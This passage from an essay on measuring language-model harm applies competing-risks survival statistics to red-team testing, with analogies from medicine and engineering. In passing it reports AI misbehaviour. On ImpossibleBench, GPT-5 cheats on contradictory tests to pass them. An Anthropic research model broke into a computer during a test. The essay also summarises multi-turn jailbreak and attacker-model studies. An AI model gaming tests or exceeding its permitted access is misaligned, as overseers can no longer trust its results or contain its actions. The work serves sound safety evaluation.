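where h is the total hazard, 0.30 in the example. The incidence of A levels off at 0.02/0.30, or 6.7%, because one in fifteen endings is a case of A. The conversation's length hardly matters after the first ten turns or so. A developer who would accept a 4% risk of A per conversation could allow two turns (3.4%) but not three, while one who would accept 7% would need no turn limit at all.

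### What each percentage means

| Calculation | By turn 3 | By turn 20 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | 4.38% | 6.7% | How often does a conversation with this system end in A? |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, other endings censored | 5.88% | 33.2% | How often would A occur if nothing else ended conversations and its hazard stayed at 2%? |
| Refused conversations dropped | 9.68% | 39.8% | Of the conversations that did not end in refusal, how many produced A? |

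The Kaplan–Meier figure for harm A is 1 − 0.98^3 at turn 3 and 1 − 0.98^20 at turn 20. It estimates net risk if the censoring is uninformative. It can't be the probability that A comes first, because the same calculation at turn 20 gives 45.6% for harm B and 99.7% for refusal, and the three figures add up to 179%. The cumulative incidences and the share of conversations still open always add up to 100%.

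Dropping refused conversations gives a figure that is hard to use, because nobody knows at the start whether a conversation will end in refusal. It also makes a cautious model look worse, because each case of A becomes a larger share of the remaining conversations as refusals increase.

Selecting runs by their outcome also distorts average times. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety-testing models, reports the mean number of turns before a model first complies, counting only the runs in which it eventually did. Under one multi-turn attack, the mean was 5.8 turns for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.9 for GPT-4o. Sonnet's lower mean does not show that it is easier to break. Under another attack, Sonnet never fully complied on any of 200 goals and so has no mean, while GPT-4o's is 4.7. *MUSE* warns that these means do not describe how quickly models fail in general.

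Cumulative incidence describes one conversation, but many users can start another. Ten independent conversations of up to 20 turns would produce A at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0666)^10, or about 50%.

These conversations last 3.3 turns on average, so ten of them contain about 33 turns, each with a 2% risk of A. The refusals force the user to start again but do little to reduce the risk per turn.

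The conversations may not be independent. Bouke's limits for a group of agents also apply to repeated conversations. If each conversation has a 6.7% risk of A, the chance of at least one A in ten conversations is between 6.7% and 67%, depending on how the outcomes are related. As with repeated draws, the chance is lower when a few requests account for most of the risk, so a team concerned about persistent users should repeat whole conversations from the same prompt.

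### How a safety improvement can raise another harm

Competition does not bias the cause-specific hazard, because the hazard at each turn is the share of conversations still open that produce A at that turn. An analyst who labels B and refusals as censoring gets the same 2%. The error comes from then combining the hazards of A alone across turns and treating the result as the probability that a conversation ends in A.

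The cumulative incidence of A, however, depends on every hazard in the system. Four versions of the example illustrate this at turn 20.

| Version | A | B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hazards (2%, 3%, 25%) | 6.7% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| Hazard of B cut from 3% to 1% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 89.2% |
| Hazard of A cut from 2% to 1% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Hazard of refusal cut from 25% to 10% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 64.1% |

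Cutting the hazard of B raises the incidence of A from 6.7% to 7.1%, although a conversation that is still open at a given turn is no more likely to produce A on that turn. The incidence rises because some conversations that used to end in B now stay open long enough to produce A. The total risk of harm still falls from 16.7% to 10.7%. A team that saw only the figures for A might conclude that the new safety training had made the model less safe.

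The effect is larger in the last row, where a developer makes the model refuse less often, perhaps because users complained, and the incidence of both harms nearly doubles. The extra harm is real and matters for a release decision, but retraining the model on A would not address its cause.

Bouke discusses a possible real case from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 was allowed to flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one group of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The model may have flagged tasks on which it would otherwise have cheated later, or the new option may have made it less inclined to cheat at every step. The benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so we cannot distinguish these explanations from the published rates.

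Only 20 of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited recorded both safe stopping and a harmful or rule-breaking outcome as separate results.

An agent's hazard can also fall because its surroundings became safer. Bouke writes the hazard of an unauthorised effect as the probability that the agent attempts one times the probability that the attempt succeeds. In one study the audit covers, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. Tighter permissions could lower the second figure without changing the first.

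### Regression with several types of event

A team may also want to know how the risk of A varies with the language of the conversation, the system prompt or the model version. One approach is to model the cause-specific hazard. Talokar and colleagues did this for the language of an attack, using a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each characteristic:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

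Each harmful intent had its own baseline, so the comparison between languages did not depend on which intents were harder to achieve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* instead fitted a logistic regression with one row per agent per step. Both studies had a single type of event. With several types, the analyst fits a model for each and puts all the predicted hazards into the formula for F_A. If exp(β) is 2 for A, A is twice as likely at the next turn in an open conversation.

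In 1999 Jason Fine and Robert Gray proposed a way to model cumulative incidence directly. Their model uses the **subdistribution hazard**, which keeps conversations in the denominator after they have ended in B or a refusal. Only cases of A leave it. In the example, the denominators at the first three turns are 10,000, 9,800 and 9,660, so the subdistribution hazards are 2%, 1.43% and 1.01%. Multiplying the survival shares gives

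0.98 × 0.9857 × 0.9899 = 0.9562,

and subtracting this from 1 gives 4.38%, the cumulative incidence.

It is strange to treat a closed conversation as still able to produce harm. *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025) calls this condition unnatural and says that Fine and Gray added it mainly for convenience. It makes the hazard itself hard to interpret but makes the effect of a characteristic on cumulative incidence easy to read. If a characteristic multiplies the subdistribution hazard by exp(β), then in continuous time

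1 − F_A(n | x) = [1 − F_A0(n)]^exp(βx),

where F_A0 is the incidence when x is zero. A positive coefficient means a higher incidence at every time. If the baseline incidence is 10% and exp(β) is 2, the new incidence is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

In the version with fewer refusals, a Fine–Gray model would give a positive coefficient because the incidence of A rises, even though its cause-specific hazard is unchanged. A positive coefficient therefore does not show that the language model has become more inclined to produce A. The Fine–Gray model would also be wrong to assume that a single exponent turns the old incidence into the new one at every turn, since the exponent needed is 1.00 at turn 1, 1.18 at turn 3 and 1.99 at turn 20.

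Cause-specific regression is therefore better for testing whether a change to a model affected its tendency to produce a harm. The Fine–Gray model suits forecasts of how often the harm will occur, if refusals and other harms are as common in deployment as in the test. Even then, it may not forecast better than a Cox model that treats competing events as censoring. *Competing Risks* compared the two in a study of heart disease, with death as the competing event, and their ten-year prediction errors were almost identical (0.085 and 0.084; lower is better).

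Both kinds of regression can mislead, and Sørensen (2026), in *An introduction to competing risks in epidemiology*, warns against using either without understanding how it relates to basic measures of risk. Showing absolute risks beside the regression helps. *Hemiarthroplasty and total hip arthroplasty in 30,830 patients with hip fractures* did this by plotting the cumulative incidence of repeat surgery for each type of operation in addition to using a Cox model.

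### Hip replacements and the risk of death

Hip-replacement registries record when patients have a revision, an operation to remove or replace part of the implant. Many patients are old and die before they need one. Registries have often treated these deaths as censoring, which assumes that the patients who died would have had the same chance of a later revision as those still living.

*Competing risks survival analysis applied to data from the Australian Orthopaedic Association* (Gillam, Ryan and colleagues, 2010) measured the resulting error by calculating the five-year risk of revision with both methods for Australian patients who had surgery between 2002 and 2008.

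| Patients | Died during the study | One minus Kaplan–Meier | Cumulative incidence | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, Thompson implant | 56% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Hip fracture, Austin Moore implant | 63% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 52% |
| Hip fracture, aged 75–84, one-piece implant | 56% | 6.3% | 4.3% | 46% |
| Arthritis, aged 70 or over, total replacement | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Arthritis, under 70, total replacement | 2% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 1.4% |

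The error is large only where many patients die, and the timing of revisions probably matters too. Fewer patients died with the Thompson implant than with the Austin Moore, but the overestimate was greater. A larger share of the Thompson revisions came late, when few patients were still being followed, so each revision moved the Kaplan–Meier curve a long way.

The choice of method can also change whether one implant looks worse than another. For patients aged 75 to 84 with a fracture, the log-rank test, which compares hazards, showed a clear difference in revision between one-piece and unipolar implants (p = 0.006). Gray's test, which compares cumulative incidences, did not (p = 0.1), and both groups had a five-year incidence of 4.3%. Patients with one-piece implants had a higher hazard of revision but were also more likely to die before they needed one. Gillam and colleagues recommend always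 reading the incidence of revision alongside that of death. For the same reason, a red team comparing two models needs the incidence of refusals as well as that of harmful output.

Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2018) argue in *Are competing risks models appropriate to describe implant failure?* that the Kaplan–Meier figure is suitable for measuring how well the implant lasts, while cumulative incidence describes the patient's risk of another operation. The same distinction applies between testing a model and testing a whole product. Gillam and colleagues object that patients likely to die are also less likely to have a revision, so the Kaplan–Meier figure is not a valid estimate even for patients who stay alive. The disagreement is partly about whether death and revision are independent, which can't be determined from registry data alone.

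Medical papers often make the choice without discussing it. *Competing Risks* summarises a 2016 review by van Walraven and McAlister of 100 papers in prominent medical journals. Nearly half used Kaplan–Meier estimates despite competing events, and a third of those overstated the risk by more than 10%. *The importance of considering competing risks in recurrence analysis of intracranial meningioma* found that 159 of 169 studies of this brain tumour published since 2020 used Kaplan–Meier and only 10 used Aalen–Johansen.

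In some studies, censoring patients at death makes little difference. *Influence of Obesity on Mid-term Revision Rates and Mortality*, a German study of planned hip replacements, also does this, and Gillam and colleagues' results for arthritis patients suggest the error in such a group is small. By the same reasoning, a red team can safely ignore competing endings if they affect only 1% or 2% of its runs, but not if refusals end most of them.

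### A device with two ways to fail

Device-G, from a 1998 textbook by William Meeker and Luis Escobar, is a well-known engineering example of competing failures. In *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, Meeker (2016) explains that the device had a design life of 300,000 cycles but was failing in the field sooner than expected. According to *deviceg*, the documentation for a software copy of the data, voltage spikes during electrical storms caused most of the early failures by damaging an unprotected component. Failures from ordinary wear began after about 100,000 cycles.

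ReliaSoft's *Competing Failure Modes* reproduces the records for all 30 units. By 300,000 cycles, 15 had failed from voltage surges and 7 from wear, and 8 were still running. Since no unit left the test early, the cumulative incidences are 15/30 and 7/30.

| Cause | Cumulative incidence | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Wear | 23.3% | 44.2% |

The two methods nearly agree for surges because most surge failures came before any unit had worn out. They differ greatly for wear because surges had destroyed many units that might have worn out later. In a red team's data, the methods will also differ greatly for harms that usually appear late in a conversation.

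The Kaplan–Meier column is useful for planning a repair. If engineers fully protected the component from surges, and the two causes were independent, wear failures would rise from 23% to 44% and total failures would fall from 73% to 44%. A manager who expected wear failures to stay at 23% would order too few spare parts.

Combining the two causes also hides how the risk changes over time. Meeker fitted one Weibull curve, a common model for lifetimes, to all the failures and got a shape parameter of 0.93. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, so the device appears to have a nearly constant failure rate. ReliaSoft's separate fits correspond to shapes of about 0.67 for surges and 4.3 for wear, so the surge hazard falls with use while the wear hazard rises steeply. A flat hazard for "any harm" over a long conversation could likewise hide one harm that becomes rarer and another that becomes more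 common.

The forecast for the repaired device assumes that the two causes of failure are independent. *A Model for Censored Reliability Data with Two Dependent Failure Modes* (2022) fitted a model that allows them to be related, and estimated a mean life of 210,000 or 220,000 cycles, depending on the fitting method. Each device fails only once, so the data do not show when it would have failed from the other cause. An engineer would have to protect the component on some devices and keep running them to find out.

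### Errors that differ between groups

Treating competing events as censoring can also distort comparisons between groups. *Competing Risks* derives the size of the error. Let K be the net risk of A by a given time and F its cumulative incidence. Then

(K − F)/K = the probability that a competing event comes first in a case where A would otherwise have occurred by that time.

In the 10,000-conversation example, this is (33.2 − 6.7)/33.2, or 80%, at turn 20. Of the conversations that would have produced A if nothing else could end them, four in five end some other way first. (Gillam and colleagues divide by F instead of K, so their percentages are larger for the same gap.)

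The error is greater in groups with more competing events. Suppose the model refuses at 25% of turns in English but only 5% in another language, and the hazards of A and B are the same in both. By turn 20, the incidence of A is 6.7% in English and 17.6% in the other language. The Kaplan–Meier method gives 33.2% for both, so the two groups look equally safe, although users of the other language are 2.6 times as likely to have a conversation that ends in A.

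*Competing Risks* looked for such effects in the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 4,434 people for more than 20 years. The event was cardiovascular disease, and the competing event was death from another cause. During the study, 25.6% of people aged 50 or over died from another cause, compared with 11.0% of younger people. Accounting for these deaths improved predictions more for the older group. At one year, the average squared prediction error for older people fell by 0.022, and the gap between the age groups narrowed by 0.017.

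By ten years, however, the gap had narrowed by only 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In theory, the improvement should grow over time, because ignoring deaths causes more error as more people die. Differences in how well the models fitted the data may explain much of the early improvement.

The paper also applied US treatment guidelines to people over 40, using a 10% risk of disease within ten years as the threshold for treatment. Accounting for competing deaths prevented unnecessary treatment for 1.8% of them, but left an additional 0.2% without treatment they needed. The overtreatment caused by ignoring deaths was 3.5 times greater for men than for women. Competing deaths can explain only part of this difference, because they were almost as common among women (16.8%) as among men (18.9%). Men also had nearly twice the rate of cardiovascular disease, so more of them may have been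 close to the threshold, where a small error changes the decision.

### Competing risks in language-model studies

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used competing-risk estimators to separate types of harmful output from a language model. Existing survival analyses combine these types. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), for example, followed conversations for up to ten turns and counted a failure at the first response that scored below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. Its Kaplan–Meier curves describe the time to any unsafe answer, so they can't show which harm came first.

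Bouke's work comes closest, setting out the Aalen–Johansen estimator for agents whose runs can end in approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside their permitted scope. But Bouke ran the estimator only on a small local model to check that the code worked, and none of the 102 audited evaluations released all the data the estimator needs. We therefore don't know how much competing endings distort published red-team results. The hip data suggest that the distortion could be large wherever refusals end most conversations.

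### Sampling past the first harm

A red team working with fresh draws can continue after the first harm, whereas a doctor can't observe a relapse after a patient has died. If draw 4 produces a violent threat, draw 5 still starts from a clean copy of the prompt. The team can take a fixed number of draws from every prompt, have the judge check each response for every type of harm, and record the first draw on which each type appears. Harm B then no longer prevents the team from seeing harm A, so only the budget censors the time to each harm.

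Suppose 10% of prompts produce A on 10% of draws and B on 40%, never both on the same draw, and the other prompts produce neither. The true average rate of A is 1% per draw.

| Design, with up to 20 draws per prompt | Measured rate of A per draw | Prompts that yield A |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first harm of either type | 0.11% | 2.0% |
| Take all 20 draws | 1.0% | 8.8% |

Early stopping underweights the risky prompts, as it does with a single type of harm, and B comes first in four out of five of those prompts. Taking all 20 draws requires only about 10% more sampling in this example, because sampling never stops early for most prompts.

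The judge must be able to give a response more than one label, since the same response can contain both a threat and personal data. If the judge reports only the most serious harm, the less serious one will still be undercounted. Engineers have related methods for products that can fail repeatedly. VIVA Pressbooks' *Topics in Survival Analysis* covers these methods separately from competing risks and uses a car as its example.

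Continuing after the first harm is less simple within a conversation, because that harm becomes part of the text the model responds to. After producing B, a model might comply more readily with a request for A, or it might become more cautious. *Time-To-Inconsistency* found that the hazard of abandoning a correct answer changed with the course of the conversation, so there is little reason to assume that the hazard of A stays the same after B.

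A team can continue conversations past the first harm if it analyses the turns before and after that harm separately. If harm A appears at 2% of turns before any harm B and at 8% of turns afterwards, B may have made A more likely, or the conversations that produced B may have been riskier from the start. Comparing repeated runs of the same prompt helps to distinguish these explanations. Statisticians call a model with separate hazards for each stage a multi-state model.

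Later events can matter as much as the first harm. Bouke describes an Anthropic research model that broke into a computer during a test, then stopped its attack after recognising that the computer was unrelated to its task. An analysis that ends at the first harm includes the break-in but not the decision to stop.

To estimate the risk of A without B, the tester can return to the transcript just before B appeared and sample that turn again until the response contains no B. The conversation then continues from the new response. This simulates a filter that replaces every response containing B. In the 10,000-conversation example, the hazard of A would rise slightly, from 2% to 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1%, because some of the replacement responses would contain A. With an agent, the tester must also restore the files and accounts the agent was using, since a deleted database could make the next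 harm impossible.

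## Conversations that end for reasons linked to risk

In the example of 10,000 conversations with two kinds of harm, every open conversation was equally likely to end in a refusal. Real refusals are more selective because safety training teaches a model to close the conversations that look most dangerous, so the ones that stay open tend to be safer. An analyst who treats refusals as censoring and applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that the closed conversations, had they continued, would have had the same risk as the open ones. Cumulative incidence needs no independence assumption about refusals counted as competing events, so the error affects only estimates of net risk and anything based on them.

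### Which way the estimate errs

The direction of the error depends on whether the runs that stop are riskier or safer than the runs that continue.

When refusals end risky conversations, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of harm is too low, just as a clinical trial undercounts deaths when its sickest patients withdraw.

Account bans usually bias the estimate in the same direction, because a provider tends to ban an account after its filters flag dangerous content. A ban also ends every open conversation on the account at once. If a tester had 200 related conversations open, an interval that treats them as 200 independent endings will be too narrow. A ban for sending too many queries is less of a concern, since it has little to do with what the model was about to write.

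Testers who give up on hard prompts cause the opposite error. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts yield harm on 2% of draws and the other half never do. The tester allows 50 draws per prompt but drops all the zero-risk prompts after ten draws because they get only flat refusals. The true share of prompts that yield harm within 50 draws is 31.8%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 59.5%, because after draw 10 it uses the prompts still being tested to represent the abandoned ones. The plain success share, which counts abandoned prompts as failures, is correct here only because those prompts carried no risk, and it would be too low if they had carried some.

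Moving the budget towards promising prompts also inflates the pooled rate. If 10 of 100 prompts have a 5% risk per draw and the other 90 have 0.1%, the average risk is 0.59%. A tester who spends half of all draws on the ten risky prompts will measure 2.55%. Adaptive budgets can still give valid estimates if the team fixes the rule in advance and the analysis accounts for it.

### Attackers that stop attacking

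An automated attacker can also stop attacking without ending the conversation. The log then contains safe turns in which nobody was trying to cause harm, so the estimated hazard is too low.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that in preliminary 30-turn runs, an attacker model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B began to abandon its objective after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target model for its thoughtful insights. Suppose each genuine attack turn carries a 3% risk of harmful output. A persistent attacker would elicit harmful output in 59.9% of 30-turn conversations, but one that stopped attacking after turn 15 would do so in only 36.7%. An analyst who didn't read the attacker's messages would report the lower figure as the risk over 30 turns of attack.

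For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to mirror the target's tone. The attacker pursued five harmful objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation per pairing, 15 in total. An output counted as harmful if at least two of three judge models gave it 4 or more on a five-point scale. Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 55%) produced a harmful output, three at turn 1 and one at turn 2.

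The attacker refused to write an attack on three turns, all in conversations with Gemini. The target received no message on those turns, so counting them as safe makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. The average length reported in the paper implies 41 turns over the five Gemini conversations, so the three lost turns are about 7% of the total, though the paper describes them as three of ten possible attack turns. With only five conversations, chance affects Gemini's result much more than the lost turns do.

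Other attacker models could lose far more turns to refusals. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. At that rate, a ten-turn conversation would contain one or two real attacks on average, so finding no harm in ten turns would be very weak evidence of safety.

In the conversations without harm, the targets' scores settled close to outright refusal by turns 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley considers this consistent with models that detect an attack and harden against it, but a weakening attacker would produce the same pattern. A judge that also scored the attacker's messages could help separate the two explanations. The analyst could then count only the turns on which the attacker was still pursuing its objective, or censor each run when the attacker drifted from it.

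That censoring may be informative. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. If so, the attacker fails most often against targets that are already resisting, and the runs it continues will overstate the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a team holds 10,000 conversations to test for one kind of harm, and half of them are risky. At each turn, 4% of the risky conversations still open produce harm and 46% end for another reason, such as a refusal. The other 5,000 conversations never produce harm, and 10% of those still open end at each turn.

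| Turn | Risky: open | Risky: harm | Risky: ended | Others: open | Others: ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 2,300 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 100 | 1,150 | 4,500 | 450 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 50 | 575 | 4,050 | 405 |

An analyst who pools the two groups gets hazards of 200/10,000, 100/7,000 and 50/5,300. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is

0.98 × 0.9857 × 0.9906 = 0.957,

or a 4.3% risk of harm by turn 3.

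If only harm could end a conversation, the risk of harm by turn 3 would be 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, in the risky half and zero in the other half. The net risk is the average of the two, 5.8%. The pooled estimate is too low because risky conversations end sooner than the others. They make up only 24% of the conversations open at turn 3, whereas they would make up 48% without the other endings.

If the log shows which group each conversation belongs to, the analyst can run the Kaplan–Meier estimator on each group separately. The hazard in the risky group is 4% at every turn, which gives an estimated 11.5% probability of harmful output. Weighting the groups by their starting sizes gives an overall estimate of 5.8%. This works because the endings are uninformative within each group, though not overall.

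### Weighting by the chance of remaining observed

**Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting** makes the same correction without splitting the data. It weights each conversation still under observation by one over its probability of remaining observed, so that the conversation also represents similar ones that ended.

Of the 5,000 risky conversations, 4,800 got through turn 1 without harm, and 2,500 of those stayed open. The probability of staying open was 2,500/4,800, or 0.52, so each risky conversation still open at turn 2 counts as 1.92 conversations. Among the others, 4,500 of 5,000 stayed open, which gives a weight of 1.11. The same proportions stay open after turn 2, so the weights at turn 3 are the squares of the turn 2 weights.

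| Turn | Weight, risky | Weight, others | Weighted open | Weighted harms | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.11 | 9,800 | 192 | 1.96% |
| 3 | 3.69 | 1.23 | 9,608 | 184 | 1.92% |

At turn 2, for example, 2,500 × 1.92 + 4,500 × 1.11 comes to 9,800 before rounding. That is exactly the number of conversations that would have been open if only harm could end them. Multiplying the survival shares gives

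0.98 × 0.9804 × 0.9808 = 0.942,

which is again a net risk of 5.8%.

Weighting has little advantage over splitting when there are two groups, but real logs contain many features, and some change during the conversation. A partly compliant answer at turn 2 might make both a refusal at turn 3 and a harm at turn 4 more likely. The analyst can't sort conversations by that answer at the start, because it hasn't happened yet. With weighting, the analyst fits a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts the probability that a conversation stays open at each turn, given everything recorded so far. The weight is one over the product of these probabilities.

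Weighting fails if some kind of conversation never stays open. If the model closed every risky conversation at turn 1, none would be left to weight. If only one in 100 stayed open, each of those would count as 100 conversations, and the estimate would depend on a handful of them. A report should therefore show the largest weights, as it should for importance sampling.

A well-known clinical use of weighting comes from a trial of two drugs for preventing a type of pneumonia in AIDS patients. *A controlled trial of trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole* reported 14 recurrences among 154 patients assigned to that drug and 36 among 156 assigned to inhaled pentamidine, but survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

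In *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) argued that a comparison of Bactrim with another drug had missed a real benefit of Bactrim because many patients switched to the other drug or stopped treatment. They treated each patient as censored at the first switch or stop. Such censoring is probably informative, since a patient's health can affect both the decision to switch and the chance of dying. They therefore weighted the patients who remained, using health measures recorded during the trial, and found evidence that Bactrim improved survival.

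Their analysis estimates what would have happened if everyone had stayed on the assigned drug, while the original comparison measures what happened to the groups as assigned. A red team estimating net risk does the same as their analysis when it censors conversations at a refusal, and its estimate depends just as heavily on having recorded what led to the refusal.

### When nobody recorded the group

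Suppose the log doesn't show which conversations were risky. Each conversation has two potential times: the turn at which harm would occur if nothing else ended it, and the turn at which it would end if no harm occurred. The log contains only the earlier of the two.

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that such data cannot show whether the two times are related. Whatever their true relationship, some pair of unrelated times would produce exactly the same data.

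In the pooled example, the hazards of harm are 2%, 1.43% and 0.94% at the three turns, and the hazards of ending are 28%, 22.9% and 18.5%. A set of 10,000 identical conversations with these hazards, in which harm and endings are independent, would produce the same log as the mixture of risky and harmless conversations, but their net risk would be 4.3% instead of 5.8%. Collecting more conversations would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same counts at any sample size.

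Tsiatis gives an example in which the probability of surviving one cause of death to age t₁ and another to age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term links the two causes. If the first cause were the only one, survival to age t would be exp(−0.1t), or 37% at age 10. An analysis that assumes independence gives exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14%, even with perfect data. Tsiatis also warned that researchers who assumed independence were often falsely reassured when their model reproduced the observed deaths, because a model with independent causes can always do that.

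The theorem applies to data that contain only the times and types of events. Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that, under certain conditions, its conclusion no longer holds when the data also include characteristics that affect the times in a specified way, such as by multiplying the hazards. A red team could try this with features such as the language of the attack. The result would then depend on the assumed form of the effect, which is also open to doubt.

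Without further assumptions, an analyst can still give a range. In 1976 Peterson published bounds that follow from the two extreme cases. At one extreme, none of the conversations that ended would have produced harm by turn n, so the net risk equals the cumulative incidence F_A(n). At the other, all of them would have, so it also includes F_E(n), the share that ended for other reasons:

F_A(n) ≤ net risk ≤ F_A(n) + F_E(n).

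By turn 3 in the example, 350 conversations have produced harm and 5,380 have ended in some other way, so the net risk lies between 3.5% and 57.3%. The upper bound allows for harm on the turn when a conversation ended. If a refusal counts as a turn without harm, as it does in the Kaplan–Meier calculation, the 980 conversations that ended at turn 3 no longer count toward the upper bound, which falls to 47.5%.

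Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe Peterson's bounds as pointwise sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow the range at a particular time without adding assumptions. They also note that Crowder found the bounds weaker for a whole curve, since some curves between them are impossible.

The width of the range equals the share of conversations that ended for other reasons. If refusals end 2% of a team's conversations, the bounds are two percentage points apart and may be all the team needs. With half of conversations ending in refusal, the bounds mainly show how much the estimate depends on assumptions.

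Public health has comparable problems. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* notes that age-adjusted US cancer mortality was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, which many people took as proof that the government's campaign against cancer had failed. Mortality from cardiovascular disease fell sharply over the same period. The two diseases probably share causes, so some people who survived because of better heart care may have been especially likely to die of cancer.

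### Assuming a degree of dependence

Peterson's range includes extreme cases that few people would believe. A sensitivity analysis calculates the net risk under several assumed strengths of dependence between harm and conversation endings.

One way to do this uses a **copula**, a function that joins two distributions by specifying how they depend on each other. *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (Zheng and Klein, 1996) showed that the data determine net survival if the copula is known. Zheng and Klein's method, the copula-graphic estimator, was published in 1995 and reduces to Kaplan–Meier when the assumed dependence is zero.

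The calculation is short for the Clayton copula, a common choice in survival analysis. Let O be the share of conversations still open, S the net survival from harm, and G the equivalent for other endings. The copula assumes that

O^(−θ) = S^(−θ) + G^(−θ) − 1,

where a larger θ means stronger dependence. When a harm occurs, S falls and G stays the same, so S^(−θ) must rise by exactly as much as O^(−θ) does. The analyst can observe O just before and just after the harms at each turn. Adding up the rises gives S.

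In the example, harms at turn 1 reduce O from 1 to 0.98. At turn 2 they reduce it from 0.70 to 0.69, and at turn 3 from 0.53 to 0.525. With θ = 2, the rises in O^(−2) are 0.041, 0.060 and 0.068, so

S^(−2) = 1 + 0.041 + 0.060 + 0.068 = 1.169.

This gives S = 0.925, a net risk of 7.5%.

Analysts usually express the strength of dependence as Kendall's tau, which is θ/(θ + 2) for this copula. For two conversations chosen at random, tau is the probability that the one with the earlier potential harm also has the earlier potential ending, minus the probability that it has the later one. Tau is 0 when the times are unrelated and 1 when they always fall in the same order.

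| Assumed Kendall's tau | Net risk by turn 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 (Kaplan–Meier) | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 10.3% |
| 0.8 | 29.3% |

A tau of about 0.36 would give the true figure of 5.8%, but the pooled log contains no evidence for that value. The table is more useful for checking a decision. A developer who would accept a net risk of 10% can see that the risk would exceed that limit only if tau were about 0.6 or more.

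Even this conclusion depends on the choice of copula. The Gumbel copula, which links the earliest harms and endings more tightly, gives a net risk of 14.1% at a tau of 0.5, almost twice the Clayton figure. A team should therefore try more than one copula before deciding that a result is safe from this kind of error.

Emura and Chen, in *Analysis of Survival Data with Dependent Censoring*, note that the copula-graphic estimator is of limited use with real medical data because it can't handle many recorded characteristics. The method in Scharfstein and Robins (2002), *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjusts for recorded characteristics and then varies the assumed strength of any remaining dependence. That approach suits red teams because the information in their logs usually accounts for some refusals but not all.

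### Tracing patients lost to clinics

Another way to deal with missing outcomes is to find some of them. HIV clinics in Africa did this in the 2000s, when millions of people were starting treatment and many stopped coming to appointments. The clinics often didn't know whether a missing patient had moved to another clinic, given up treatment or died.

UCSF's *Measuring Outcomes of Antiretroviral Treatment in Africa* (2008) describes a study at a clinic in Mbarara, Uganda, that had lost contact with 829 of its 3,628 patients. A health educator looked for 128 of them and found out whether 111 were alive. Including these findings raised estimated mortality from 1.7% to 7.5% one year after the start of treatment, and from 2.3% to 12.2% after three years.

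In *A Causal Framework for Understanding the Effect of Losses to Follow-up*, Geng, Glidden and colleagues (2012) gave a weight of 1 to patients who had stayed in contact or whose deaths the clinic already knew about. They gave each of the 111 traced patients a weight of 829/111, or 7.47, to represent all 829 lost patients, and gave the untraced patients a weight of zero. The 32 deaths among the traced patients therefore represented about 239 deaths, whereas the clinic had known of only 57 in the whole group.

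The same paper tested whether inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting could have made the correction from clinic records alone, using a comparison of deaths among men and women with similar health at the start. Men's odds of death were 1.81 times those of women in an unweighted analysis and 1.87 times after weighting for censoring. When the traced patients were included, the ratio was 1.05, leaving almost no difference between men and women.

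Weighting failed because death caused patients to be lost to follow-up. When a patient died and nobody told the clinic, the clinic recorded only missed appointments. Weighting on measurements from earlier visits could not remove this link between loss and death. Geng and colleagues also had few measurements, typically two blood counts per patient during follow-up, and they acknowledge that more might have improved the weights.

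A red team has the same problem if a filter closes a conversation because the response being written is harmful. Weights based on earlier turns can't fully correct for this.

Larger studies found similar errors. *Estimation of mortality among HIV-infected people on antiretroviral treatment in east Africa* (Geng, Odeny and colleagues, 2015) covers 34,277 patients at 14 clinics, which had lost contact with 5,780 of them. The researchers picked 991 of the lost patients at random and learned what had happened to 860, of whom 233 had died. Including these outcomes raised the three-year mortality estimate from 3.9% to 12.5%.

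Tracing also changed comparisons between places. After adjustment for patients' health, the hazard of death in Kampala was half that in Mbarara in the uncorrected data, but 1.5 times as high as Mbarara's in the corrected data. A red team comparing two models could similarly rank them in the wrong order if one model ends risky conversations more often than the other.

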